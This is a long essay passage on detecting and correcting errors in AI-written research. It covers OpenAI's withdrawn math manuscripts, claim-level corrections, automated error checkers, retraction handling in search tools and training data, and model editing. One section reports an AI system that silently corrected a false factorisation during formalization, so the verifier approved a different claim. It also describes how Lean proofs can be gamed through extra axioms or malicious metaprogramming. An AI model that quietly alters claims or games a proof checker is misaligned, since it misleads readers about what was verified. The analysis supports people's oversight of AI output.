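*OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 金融界, cites a spokesperson on OpenAI's general policy. The company tries to correct errors promptly and withdraws a paper if it cannot repair it. Under this policy, withdrawal is a last resort that applies to one paper at a time, and an error in one paper does not affect the standing of an unrelated one.

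The 17 changed manuscripts make up 2.4% of the release. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, consider repairs on this scale normal for mathematics at the research frontier. But the figure covers only the first day, so the number of errors could be higher. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch that he was not surprised to see one error spread to three manuscripts and suspected people would find more. According to Actu Alt Plus, 419 of the 719 main results left after the withdrawals had no computer-checked proof.

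Two families of related results, on Kähler minimal models and Lipschitz heights, accounted for 10 of the 17 manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew or revised. Manuscripts in one family may share methods and assumptions, so an error in one is a reason to check the others, even if they don't formally depend on it. A publisher could flag the whole family during that check and withdraw only the results that fail.

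OpenAI's grouping of its results makes this kind of check easier. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an outside catalogue of part of the release, lists the results by numbered family and marks the families that have a computer-checked proof. It repeats OpenAI's warning that some results without such a proof "could have issues". The catalogue links to the papers on GitHub instead of hosting copies, so its links should lead to OpenAI's current versions. But its descriptions of the papers will go out of date unless someone edits them.

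One family contains a real counterpart to claim 7 in the water filter report. It includes a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a long-standing conjecture about problems that are hard to solve even approximately. Mathematicians already knew that the conjecture would settle exactly how well a computer can approximate certain other problems, including Max-Cut, which asks for the best way to divide a network in two. A separate manuscript in the family proves the Max-Cut result directly from older theorems, so that result would have stood even if the proof of the conjecture had failed. The catalogue's entry describes these direct proofs as independent, so readers do not have to work this out.

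Several conditions made the correction easier than usual. OpenAI controlled all the manuscripts, knew which ones reused the faulty construction and could change them without asking anyone. Only a day had passed, so few outsiders could have built on the results. Even so, OpenAI had to clarify dependencies in some of the revised manuscripts, which means its original record of these dependencies was incomplete.

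The company also relied on other people to look for errors. An association of professional mathematicians that campaigns to protect mathematics from AI objected that mathematicians had not asked for this work, and called the release of more than 700 documents at once a display of power. According to 金融界, the mathematician Terence Tao shared the statement. The complaint is relevant to claim-level correction in general, because correcting a report properly requires finding all its errors, while one is enough to withdraw it. AI systems can produce claims much faster than specialists can examine them.

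### Repairing one step of a proof

A proof is the easiest kind of document to correct claim by claim, because each step has to follow from earlier ones. *GenLimitLib* (2026) gives an example from the theory of language generation, which studies when an algorithm can produce new valid examples of an unknown language after seeing some. While translating a published proof into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, the researchers found that one of the proof's intermediate claims was false.

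The proof used a procedure that adds languages to a list one at a time. For each new language, the procedure looks at groups of languages on the list that include it and have only finitely many sentences in common. The score it stores is the largest number of sentences that any such group has in common, and it also stores a group that reaches this number. But the first language may have no such group, in which case the procedure stores an empty group and a score of zero, and the claim as written fails.

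The rest of the proof needed only a weaker claim, that no group of this kind has more sentences in common than the stored score, and the researchers proved it. The original algorithm and the final theorem did not change. Under Doyle's rule, the theorem would have gone out when the intermediate claim failed and come back in as soon as someone supplied the weaker one. A retraction would have removed a true theorem from the literature because of a false step that a short argument could replace.

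*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a larger project that kept a record of such repairs. The project translated part of a famous result about quantum computing into Lean and kept 25 "gap notes" on places where the published proof needed attention. Each note has an identifier and gives the problem's location, category and severity, and how the researchers resolved it. It also gives the problem's scope, meaning whether the problem is in a proof or in the statement that the proof supports.

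One medium-severity note concerns an error bound that the paper printed as 46*km*. The losses at each stage actually add up to 46*k*²*m*, which still fits within an overall bound of 100*k*²*m*. Another note concerns a difference in conventions and records no defect in the theorem. A more difficult gap, in which a substitution left an error term that nothing in the argument absorbed, took 11 days to repair, from 5 to 16 May 2026. Someone who uses the theorem can check the scope and severity columns and skip most of the 25 notes.

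A repair can also fail to reach the text that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid flow, together with a version in Lean. Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, of King's College London and the University of Cambridge, compared the two. According to Actu Alt Plus, they found that an estimate needs *m*+4 derivatives in the text but *m*+5 in the Lean code, and that a bound in the code includes a term missing from the text. These differences do not make the theorem false, but the statements the computer checked are slightly different from the printed ones.

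To show how this can happen, the three researchers also gave an AI system a false factorisation to translate into Lean. The system corrected it during the translation, and the computer then approved the corrected version without checking the original. Such a repair is useful only if somebody also corrects the text. The risk that an error stays in the text is greatest when the text is written first, as it was for ten results that OpenAI released separately. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, people prepared those manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalized the arguments afterwards. A careful record would treat the printed statement and its formal version as two linked claims, each with its own status.

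### Splitting prose into claims

Outside mathematics, it is often unclear where one claim ends and the next begins. For example, a program that splits "The drug halved deaths among patients under 60 who received it within a day" into short statements may produce "The drug halved deaths", which is false for older patients and for those treated late. Keeping every condition in every claim avoids this, but the claims become long, and one wrong detail makes a whole claim false. Gunjal and Durrett examined this trade-off in *Molecular Facts* (2024) and argued that a claim should include only enough context to stand alone.

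Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) that a text's accuracy score depends on how a program splits it into claims. Two publishers using different programs could therefore report different error rates for identical reports. If a publisher switched programs, the old identifiers might no longer match the new claims, which would break the version history.

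Publishers can reduce the problem by giving identifiers only to claims that contain a number, cite a source or support the report's conclusions. They could also attach each identifier to the exact passage in the original text, so that readers see the claim with its conditions. People or models would still disagree about where some claims begin and end, but a correction can be useful even if those boundaries are slightly off.

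Omissions, which the *DealsFlow* reviewers also had to repair, are harder to handle because there is no false claim to correct. Every sentence can be true while the report as a whole misleads its readers. A publisher therefore has to attach the correction to a section or to the whole document.

### Dependencies that nobody recorded

Most prose contains no record of which claims depend on which. A reader can see that a conclusion introduced by "therefore" depends on what came before, but authors rarely state which earlier sentences it depends on. It may also depend on something the text omits, such as a default software setting. If a claim's dependency is missing from the record, Doyle's program would treat the claim as safe when it is not. That mistake is worse than having no record, because a reader who sees a claim marked as current has less reason to check it.

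Software can try to reconstruct the links between a paper's claims. In *Plato's Cave*, Kunzler Maldaner, Valle and colleagues (2026) built a system that uses a language model to turn a paper into a graph. Each point on the graph holds an excerpt, usually one to three sentences long, and one of ten labels, such as hypothesis, method, evidence or conclusion. Arrows show how the excerpts depend on one another. AI agents then search the web for evidence about each excerpt and score it on six measures, including the credibility of its sources and the soundness of its method. If the system assigns low trust to an excerpt, it also lowers the trust assigned to everything that depends on it.

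The researchers tried the system on 104 papers in economics, machine learning and psychology, drawing eight graphs of each. Of the 832 graphs, 22 (2.6%) were invalid because they used a label that did not exist or pointed to a missing excerpt. This failure rate is low, but it measures only whether the graphs had the right form. A valid graph can still have an arrow in the wrong place, and nobody checked the arrows against a human reading of the papers.

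The available test of accuracy covers whole papers. The researchers compared the system's scores with existing labels that sorted the papers into good, neutral and bad. Given a random good paper and a random bad one, the system scores the good one higher about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers chose the system's settings using the same papers, which probably inflates the result, and they did not compare the system with any other tool. They describe it as an aid to reviewers and do not claim that it can judge papers by itself.

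The graphs are also too small for correcting claims. Each has at most 16 excerpts, which is enough to outline a paper but far too few for a report with hundreds of claims. This limit may not last. The system made its graphs with GPT-5 mini, a small model that newer ones have surpassed, and each paper took about 65 minutes and cost about 15 cents. A publisher could afford to run something much larger.

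When the system passes on trust, one of its settings makes an excerpt's support depend on the weakest excerpt beneath it. Under that setting, claim 7 about the water filter would lose trust when Trial A failed, even though Trial B supports it independently. An arrow from each trial to the claim does not show whether the claim needs both trials or only one of them. The system does reward a paper for having several routes from its hypotheses to its conclusions, but this affects the paper's score and not the status of claim 7. Doyle's lists of justifications distinguish these two cases, and a graph meant for corrections would have to do so as well.

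A better solution is to record dependencies while writing. Human authors would find this tedious, but an AI system already handles its sources, calculations and notes as files and could save a link each time it uses one. Current systems often lose these links, as Hirsch and colleagues found in the research notes of Nvidia's AI-Q. Developers could require an agent to attach a source to every sentence it passes on, and have the next agent reject sentences without one. A model may still name a source it did not use, so the links would need spot checks.

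The same record could help trace errors with a common cause, such as an agent that invents references. If each claim also lists the agent, software and run that produced it as dependencies, a developer who finds a fault in one agent can flag every claim that depends on it. Some of those claims will be true, so flagging them is more suitable than withdrawing them until someone has checked them.

### Small changes that readers miss

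A correction to one sentence is easy to overlook. A reader who returns to the report may not notice that a figure has changed, and someone who has already used the old figure has no reason to look again. A report with 200 claims could also have dozens of separate statuses.

Journals' partial retractions left readers unsure which parts of an article were still valid. If each claim has an identifier, a website can mark the affected sentence, show the old wording beside the new, and put a count of withdrawn claims at the top of the report. It can also alert only the people who cited or saved that claim. No publisher has tried this with ordinary readers at scale, so it is unclear whether it would confuse them less than partial retractions did.

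A count of withdrawn claims can also mislead. Five of the eight claims about the water filter still stand without Trial A, so the report sounds mostly intact, but it has lost the two claims the district would have used to decide whether to buy the filters: the number of cases prevented and the cost of each. The publisher should say so at the top of the report, and if it cannot replace the two figures, it has little reason to keep the recommendation.

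## Checking reports before release

Before a report is released, its owner can change any sentence without telling anyone. After release, every correction has to reach readers and copies that the owner may not know about, and databases often fail to pass on even a full retraction. If corrections seldom reach everyone who saw the error, an hour of checking is more useful before release than after.

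The owner also has to check the report only once. If the owner doesn't, every careful reader has to repeat the same checks, and the others rely on the error. For a private report, a check before delivery may be the only chance to catch a mistake.

### What a check does to 200 claims

If a report makes 200 independent claims and each is 95% likely to be right, it will contain ten errors on average. The chance that it contains none is 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. The audits of Kosmos and *DealsFlow* found accuracy rates below 95%.

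A report with 200 claims, each 95% likely to be right, contains ten errors on average. A check that removes 80% of the errors leaves two on average. Each claim is then 99% likely to be right, and the chance that the report has no errors rises to about 13%. For the report to have a 50% chance of having no errors, the check would have to remove 93% of them.

Real errors often share a cause, such as a misread table that supplies many of a report's figures. Suppose the 200 claims fall into 20 groups of ten, and each group has a 5% chance of being entirely wrong and is otherwise entirely correct. Reports still average ten errors, but 36% of them contain none and the rest contain at least ten.

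Such a report can be easier or harder to check, depending on why the checker misses errors. If it misses them at random, it will almost certainly notice at least one of the ten errors in a bad group, and a person who traces that error to the table can fix the others. But if the checker misreads the table in the same way as the report, it will miss all ten. A check that catches four bad groups in five would leave 82% of reports free of errors, but each of the others would still have ten or more.

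### Matching references against databases

The simplest check is to look up each reference in databases of published work and compare the title, authors, journal and year. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested how well software does this on 2,526 references. Some were correct, and each of the others had one of 14 kinds of defect, such as an invented paper, a real paper with the wrong authors, or a DOI that leads to a different work.

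A program that tested only whether the DOI worked caught 22% of the bad references, because a bad reference may have a working DOI or no DOI at all. Twelve language models without database access caught between 48% and 92%, but they also flagged many sound references. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly flagged only 5% of sound references but missed more than half of the bad ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 70%. When GPT-5.1 could search databases, it caught 97% of the bad references instead of 84%, but its false alarm rate rose from 41% to 48% because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one search found no match.

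The usefulness of such a tool depends heavily on its false alarm rate, because most references are real. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught 92% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 16% of the sound ones. At those rates, in a report with 200 references, four of them bad, it would flag nearly all the bad ones and about 31 sound ones. Someone would have to look up about 35 references by hand to tell which were bad.

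Kim and colleagues got their best results by having a rule-based program settle the clear cases and pass only the uncertain ones to a model. This combination caught 99% of the bad references and wrongly flagged about 4% of the sound ones, which would mean about seven false alarms in the same report. But they developed the program alongside the test, so they treat the result as an upper limit.

A citation can perfectly match a real source that doesn't support the claim. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect unsuitable sources in legal writing, where a citation points to a particular passage of a court case. The models nearly always detected citations to the wrong case. When the citation led to the wrong passage of the right case, they detected only 37% to 61% of the hardest examples from court opinions and 52% to 83% of those from legal briefs. They often accepted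 a passage because it was on the same topic as the claim.

### Software that looks for errors

An AI model can also read the whole document and list its mistakes. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) did this for 2,500 papers published at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading AI conferences, and in the journal TMLR. GPT-5 looked for objective mistakes, such as an invalid proof step or a table that contradicts the text, then checked its list to remove false alarms. It flagged an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers.

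The researchers examined all 316 possible mistakes that the GPT-5 checker had flagged in 60 of the papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83.2%. They considered 86 serious enough to affect the results or mislead a reader. In a paper on optimal control, one invalid step undid three of the four main theoretical results. Many of the false alarms came from converting the PDF into text. In one case, the software dropped a square root sign and GPT-5 flagged the resulting formula. The checker had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake in each of the 60 papers, so its accuracy on other papers may differ.

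Bianchi and colleagues inserted 90 mistakes into copies of five of their own papers to measure how many the checker missed. The checker found 60% of the mistakes.

GPT-5 also suggested fixes for 207 of the 240 confirmed mistakes. Of these fixes, 157 were right and 50 were wrong or inadequate, so it correctly fixed about 65% of all the mistakes. The researchers reported a success rate of 75.8%, which counts only the mistakes for which it suggested a fix. A developer who applied every suggestion automatically would put some of the bad fixes into the text.

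GPT-5 did worse on *FLAWS*, a deliberately difficult test. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro alter papers from another AI conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. They discarded an error if the model that had written it could find it again. After this and other filters, only 7% of the errors GPT-5 had written remained. The final test had 713 altered papers, and each of five models could name up to ten suspicious passages per paper. GPT-5 found the most errors, 39.1%, but only 9% when just its top choice counted.

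Because of the filtering, the 39.1% figure applies to mistakes that remain after an AI system has checked its own work, as they would for a developer who adds a second check. It is a poor guide to ordinary mistakes, many of which are easier to spot.

Newer models catch more errors. For *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) inserted false claims, faulty reasoning, wrong formulas and experimental design errors into papers from eight fields, including econometrics and genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read each paper in one pass. It caught 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, an open-source system that goes through a paper one passage at a time and compares each passage with a running summary of the definitions and claims so far. The gain was largest for faulty reasoning, where the evidence against a sentence may be many pages away. The pooled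 findings of six models included 83.3% of the errors.

The table applies these rates to the report with 200 independent claims and ten expected errors. It assumes that every error found is corrected.

| Check | Errors found | Errors left, on average | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 on *FLAWS*, up to ten guesses | 39.1% | 6.1 | 0.2% |
| GPT-5 checker of Bianchi and colleagues | 60% | 4 | 2% |
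| OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 2.8 | 6% |
| Six models pooled | 83.3% | 1.7 | 19% |

The best result measured in these tests is therefore about four errors caught in five, though models released since June 2026 may do better. The researchers also planted their errors in papers that were mostly sound and mostly by human authors, whereas AI-written reports have other weaknesses. A checker needs the code and logs as well as the finished text to catch misplaced numbers like those Alfaqeeh and colleagues found. A search for false statements also will not find an important fact that the report leaves out.

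### Why a verified proof can prove something else

Mathematics allows a much stricter check. In Lean, a small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. It would normally reject a step with a wrong sign like the one behind OpenAI's withdrawn manuscripts.

But Tao has warned that a Lean certificate can be unsatisfactory or even worthless if an AI system produced it without expert supervision. One danger is an extra axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof. Ordinary Lean proofs rely on at most three standard axioms, but an author can add more, including the very theorem to be proved. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader who knows to check can easily detect an extra one.

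Tao's list also includes malicious metaprogramming. Lean lets authors write programs that run while it processes a file. These programs usually fill in routine steps, but a malicious one could make an unproved theorem look proved. Rechecking the finished proof with a separate program guards against this.

The last danger is a subtle mistake in the formal statement, which can make a theorem provable on a technicality. Lean checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot check that this statement means the same as the sentence in the paper's abstract.

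Suppose a paper's theorem is that every network of a certain type has a short route between any two points. If the formal definition of that type includes two conditions that no network can satisfy together, the theorem holds only because there are no such networks, and Lean will accept a very short proof. Conventions can cause similar trouble. Lean's mathematical library treats a number divided by zero as zero, so a formal equation may hold where the printed one has no meaning.

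Tao notes that the risk is greater when an AI system has also written the formal statement. This was the case with the false factorisation, where a corrected version passed.

A person therefore has to compare the printed theorem with the formal statement and every definition it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, which may run to thousands of lines. A mathematician could also write the formal statement before the AI system starts on the proof, and ask for at least one example that satisfies all the definitions, which would immediately expose the empty type of network.

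A proof checker such as Lean cannot fully check most research. It can verify that a conclusion follows from the data under stated assumptions, but not, for example, that a laboratory measured bacteria correctly.

### Penalties for unchecked AI text

Conferences and preprint servers have begun to screen for the most obvious signs that nobody checked an AI system's output. ICLR searched all submissions to its 2026 conference for references to works that did not exist. Its software compared the references with several databases and the web, but raised many false alarms, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. According to ICLR (2026), at least three people therefore looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper confirmed to contain an invented reference, but allowed authors to appeal. In a separate announcement, ICLR said it would also reject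 papers whose authors had used language models extensively without disclosing it.

The conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) acted later in the process, during final checks on papers it had already accepted for 2026. It found more than 100 that cited nonexistent works. Human experts confirmed each case, and the organisers rejected the papers, although some authors may already have booked their travel. ACL later added to its statement that these papers must go through the normal resubmission process.

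After the 2025 NeurIPS conference, the company GPTZero found invented references in 53 of the 4,841 accepted papers. *Machine learning research is not serious research* (Jessica, 2026), a sarcastically titled post on a statistics blog, describes the argument that followed over whether to retract such papers or let their authors correct them.

Thomas Dietterich, who chaired the computer science section of arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computing, takes the stricter view. Dietterich wrote in a post that 404 Media quoted that if authors clearly did not check what a language model gave them, "we can't trust anything in the paper". That inference is reasonable for an invented reference, but a simple mistake is much weaker evidence of carelessness. A venue that rejected every paper in which Bianchi and colleagues' checker found something wrong would reject almost all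 of its papers.

In May 2026 Dietterich announced arXiv's penalty for papers containing "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI output. Examples include invented references and leftover chatbot remarks, such as an instruction to fill in the real numbers from the experiment. According to Research Information, arXiv bans the authors for one year and afterwards takes their papers only if a reputable peer-reviewed venue has accepted them. The librarian Tay pointed out that Dietterich announced the penalty in a thread on X, not on a formal arXiv page.

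Two months later, arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, described a somewhat milder practice to CERN Courier (2026). Authors can ask for reinstatement after the year ends. The peer-review condition then applies in some cases, depending on the reason for the suspension, and typically ends after three papers. Sigurðsson's account is more recent and more detailed, so it is probably the better guide to what a suspended author can expect. arXiv normally holds all of a paper's authors responsible, unless someone added a name without that person's consent.

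Research integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). arXiv relies on a detection algorithm and complaints from readers. Sigurðsson told CERN Courier that tools for catching unchecked text stay useful only briefly, partly because users adapt to them. The penalty gives authors a reason to run a reference checker and delete the chatbot's remarks, but a paper that has had only these checks will pass even if nobody has looked at its calculations.

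### More papers than people can check

The most practical objection to relying on prevention is the number of documents. Submissions to arXiv, which volunteers screen, rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026 (Gault, 2026). Dietterich complained that a small share of authors take up a disproportionate amount of volunteers' time with weak papers, which can delay good ones for days or weeks. On 1 October arXiv announced a limit of two new papers per author per month, with no more than three under consideration at once. It still received 42,000 papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

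Automated checks are cheap by comparison. Bianchi and colleagues paid less than 50 cents per paper, but people still have to deal with the results. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, OpenAIReview with GPT-5.5 made about 16 comments on the first ten pages of even the stronger papers. When the researchers opened the system to the public, users liked 1.44 comments for every one they disliked. They complained most often about false alarms and trivial points.

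A publisher with a record of how claims depend on each other could reduce the work by first checking those that support the most conclusions. In the report on water filters, the health survey's figure deserves more attention than the result from a second country, because the number of cases prevented and the cost per case both depend on that figure. The publisher can also shift the work of checking to whoever produces the documents. A company that can't check 700 manuscripts before release can hold some of them back, although this delays the sound results as well.

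### When the checker misses what the writer missed

If a model has learned something false, it may write the claim and then approve it when checking the report. A different model may have learned the same mistake from the same sources. Nguyen and colleagues' six models each caught between 33% and 72% of the inserted errors, but about one in six errors escaped all of them. If the models had missed errors independently, fewer than one in a hundred would have escaped all six.

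Some of those errors may have been hard for both people and models to see. Either way, another model of the same kind will catch fewer additional errors than its individual score suggests, and it will add its own false alarms.

A model can catch some of its own mistakes when it looks again. In *FLAWS*, GPT-5 found 31% of the errors that it had written and then missed during filtering, partly because the scoring was more lenient the second time.

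The better remedy is to combine checks that fail for different reasons. A database lookup shows whether a reference is listed without relying on a model's memory. Rerunning the code can reveal a wrong number that every model rated plausible, and Lean's kernel will reject a false step even if it appears in every textbook. Claims that depend on interpretation have no such outside test. Kosmos also did worst on these claims, so a human specialist's time is most useful there.

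### Errors that appear only in use

Some faults cannot be found before release. A report may cite a study that a journal retracts a year later, or recommend a filter that worked in every published trial but clogs with the sediment in one district's wells. Readers also know things that no checker thought to look up, as Henrik Enghoff did when the millipede review credited him with papers he had never written.

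Releasing a report in stages can reveal some of these problems while few people rely on it. A developer could first send it to several specialists who intend to use the results, and publish it more widely after they have tried to use them. The developer can also repeat the reference check every month with little effort, since the databases change. If a check finds a newly retracted source, the developer has to tell the people who have already read the report.

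## Marking errors in the data that AI systems read

The next reader of a report may well be another AI system. Elicit, which makes AI tools for searching and summarising research, lets other AI systems call its report writer. According to Elicit (2026), a program can submit a question and get back a fully cited report based on hundreds of papers. Elicit's research agent can also update earlier work on a schedule and email the results to the user. A claim can therefore pass through two or three AI systems before anyone reads a summary of it.

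A notice written for people may not reach an AI system. Ex Libris' *Getting Started with Primo Research Assistant* describes a library search tool that turns a question into a database search, ranks up to 30 results and gives the abstracts of the best five to a language model, which writes the answer. A retraction can reach the model only through the title, the abstract or another field in the record, because the model never receives the watermarked PDF or the journal's web page with its warning banner.

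A model that does receive the PDF may still miss the warning. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Tay describes uploading a paper with a large "RETRACTED" stamp to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM. All three summarised it without a warning, though newer models have since replaced the ones Tay used.

Writing corrections for machines to read also saves work. Updating a paper's entry in a search index can keep its errors out of every later answer that uses the index, whereas a researcher who looks up the paper's status keeps them out of only one piece of writing. Software can also check a paper's status for every question, which few people would do.

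### Status metadata on the document

Whoever released a document can usually act first, by attaching a machine-readable record of its status. For the report on water filters, the record could list claims 2, 5 and 6 as withdrawn, give the date and link to Trial A's retraction notice. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, proposes a simpler field for whole documents that would point to whatever corrects them, such as a retraction notice or the current version of a law.

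A publisher can update its own record in minutes, but AI tools benefit only once their indexes have copied the change. Older retractions seem to reach these indexes. Gracia looked up 400 retracted papers in OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, which held 397 of them and marked 392 as retracted. That is far better than the agreement between databases that Schneider and colleagues found in 2023. But journals had retracted all 400 papers at least two years before the check, so the result doesn't show how quickly a new retraction appears in OpenAlex.

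When someone copies text elsewhere, its metadata does not go with it. Gracia also searched a large collection of French and Italian web pages for errors that the European Union had officially corrected in its laws. At least 124 of the errors still appeared in their original wording, 113 of them on sites that the EU does not run. A developer has the same problem when a user pastes part of an AI-written report into a blog.

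### Checking status at retrieval

A search tool or research agent can check each document's status before the model uses it. The tool finds candidate documents and compares their identifiers with a current list of retractions. It then removes the retracted ones or passes them to the model with a label. It should also check the references in the finished answer, because the model may omit the label or cite from memory a paper that the search never returned.

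This works quickly because an updated list affects the next question, but a tool can still leave the label out of its answer. Tay found that two tools, Primo Research Assistant and scite's assistant, retrieved records that were correctly marked as retracted and then summarised the papers without a warning. Undermind mentioned a retraction when the title in its data included the word "RETRACTED", but missed one when the title did not. NISO's rule about titles may therefore matter more for AI systems than for people. Tay advises developers to add the warning to the citation with ordinary code, so that it does not depend on the model.

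Developers also have to choose between removing retracted papers and labelling them. Tay recommends removing them by default, with an optional mode that shows them with labels for people who need them, such as historians. Removal is safer for someone who wants an overview of a subject, but it can leave the tool unable to answer a direct question about a retracted paper.

Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues, in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, asked nine free AI tools five questions about each of 15 retracted articles, including whether and why the journal had retracted it. None of the three tools designed for research answered all five questions correctly for any article. The study does not establish the reason, but a tool that has deleted both an article and its retraction notice has no source for its answers. A better design would keep retracted papers available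 for questions about them and stop the model from using them as evidence in other answers.

Stored copies are harder to check. MSK Library's *Retractions, AI, and the Risks of Biomedical Misinformation* describes a search for a cancer paper that both the publisher and PubMed had marked as retracted. The research tool SciSpace offered a PDF without a retraction notice, probably because it had saved the file before the retraction. When the librarians asked its chatbot whether the journal had retracted the article, it replied that the paper did not discuss a retraction. For files that users upload, Tay suggests that the tool extract the DOI and look it up, which works only if the file contains one. Checking papers when the tool retrieves them also does not change what the model learned in training.

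### What research tools do now

Several makers say their tools leave out retracted papers. Clarivate's *Retraction awareness* states that answers from its Web of Science Research Assistant exclude them. Ex Libris, which Clarivate owns, says Primo Research Assistant leaves out documents marked as withdrawn or retracted, as well as retraction notices. Slides from CARLI (2024), a group of academic libraries in Illinois, show that Ex Libris had documented this exclusion by October 2024. Primo nevertheless failed both of Tay's later tests, so a maker's description is not enough to show that a filter works. Leaving out the notices also means that if a retracted article gets past the filter, the notice that would contradict it is missing.

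Other makers described their methods to MIT Technology Review in September 2025. Elicit said it removed papers that OpenAlex had marked as retracted. Consensus, a search engine for research, had begun combining data from publishers, data aggregators, the Retraction Watch Database and its own web search. Its co-founder Christian Salem admitted that until recently it "didn't have great retraction data". In a test before the change, Consensus cited 18 retracted papers without a warning. It cited five in a later test with the same papers.

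Edison Scientific, the maker of Kosmos, also offers a tool that answers questions from a user's own collection of papers. According to Edison Scientific's *PaperQA2*, the tool checks for retractions when it fetches information about each paper. It then builds an index of the collection and reuses it for later questions. If a journal later retracts a paper, the index could keep the old status until the tool fetches the information again. The tool also uses a language model to infer each paper's title and DOI, and a wrong guess could make it check the wrong paper. Users can avoid this by supplying a list of titles and DOIs.

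Reference managers continue to check for retractions after the search is over. Zotero's *Retracted item notifications with Retraction Watch integration* says the program automatically checks a user's saved references and documents and warns the user who tries to cite a retracted work. Clarivate says its EndNote program gathers retracted papers into a temporary group and marks them when the user inserts citations in Microsoft Word. An AI agent that writes its own reference list would bypass these warnings unless its developer built in a similar check.

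LibKey, a tool that links library users to articles, also marks papers that cite retracted work. Its maker, Third Iron, cautions in *About Article Retractions* that such a paper may have nothing wrong with it. An AI system would need to treat this mark as a reason to check the citation rather than to drop the paper.

### Filtering or labelling before training

Developers and the people who build training datasets can remove, replace or label faulty documents before a model is trained on them, but builders of public datasets often don't. Gracia compared 38,422 retracted papers with peS2o, a public collection of scientific papers for training language models, and estimated that peS2o contains about 12,200 of them. For 79% of these, nothing in the collection mentions the retraction. An AI model did most of the reading for these figures, and Gracia co-founded the company that develops the measuring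 software. But the matching rule is simple, and 145 of 150 matches were correct when Gracia had them checked.

Removing every retracted paper would also remove sound information. Among the papers that Gracia matched, the notices cited errors or unreliable results for 27%, plagiarism for 11% and duplicate publication for 10%. A plagiarised or duplicated paper may be accurate, so a dataset builder who cares mainly about accuracy should also consider why a paper was retracted.

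Removing a document is an even worse way to handle small corrections. Gracia checked a dataset of EU laws for 2,082 passages that the EU had later corrected and found that 1,989 still had the faulty wording. For example, the French text of one directive originally required certain records to be kept for at least one year, but the corrected text requires two. A dataset builder should substitute the corrected wording, since deleting the directive would also remove the rest of its text.

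Text with errors could stay in the data with a label that marks it as unreliable. In Gracia's tests, larger models nearly always chose the right version of a passage when the prompt labelled both versions, but Gracia did not test labels in training data.

Filtering is slow because it affects only models trained afterwards. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) tested models only on articles retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended, partly because that data may not be fully up to date. After the data is collected, users still have to wait for the developer to train and release the model. A filter also misses any news story, review or AI-written report that repeats the false claim without an identifiable reference to the retracted paper.

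Outsiders usually can't tell whether a developer has filtered the data. Chauhan proposes that conferences and journals require a "training corpus card" with any AI-generated research they accept. The card would state which sources the system used, whether its developers removed retracted papers or only flagged them, and whether AI-generated papers can enter the data. Reviewers could then see which systems had no protection against such papers, though the card would not correct any errors.

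### Editing a trained model and making it forget

Once a model has learned a false claim, its developer can try to edit the model. A common method finds the weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) that connect a subject to a fact, and adjusts them until the model gives a different answer. This can take only minutes, but the developer then has to test whether anything else has changed. The edit doesn't change copies of the model that people have already downloaded.

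An edit may leave the consequences of the false claim in place. Suppose a model has learned from the water filter report that filters cut diarrhoea by 30% and that they would prevent 3,000 cases a year. It learned these claims from separate sentences, and its weights contain nothing like Doyle's list of justifications to link the second to the first. If a developer changes the 30% to 15%, the model may still predict 3,000 cases. Even if the model never learned the 3,000 figure, it may not use the edited weights when it works out the answer to a different question.

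In *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2024), Cohen, Biran and colleagues used about 5,000 edits to test whether changing one fact in a model also updates its answers about related facts. If an edit gives someone a new brother, for example, the model should also change its answer about who that brother's siblings are. The editing methods often failed to make such changes. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked best, which favours correcting what a model retrieves over changing its weights.

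Editing may also fail to change the targeted fact itself. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed that earlier tests had given models parts of the right answer while scoring them. Without this help, edits succeeded 38.5% of the time on average, compared with the 96.8% reported earlier. The methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits to the same model, far fewer than the number of retracted papers in peS2o. Both studies mostly used small models that are now old, so these rates may not apply to current ones.

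Unlearning aims to remove information from a model without replacing it, usually through further training. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained models on some of the facts they had supposedly unlearned. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the other unlearned facts, so most of the information was still there. This is a serious problem if the aim is to remove dangerous knowledge. It matters less for a false research claim, where it may be enough that the model stops repeating the claim, though later training could bring it back.

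### A score for reliance on retracted work

Developers would have more reason to add these protections if tests of AI systems measured them. Chauhan proposes a retraction-aware score:

R = 1 − (retracted works cited as support without warning ÷ all citations used as support)

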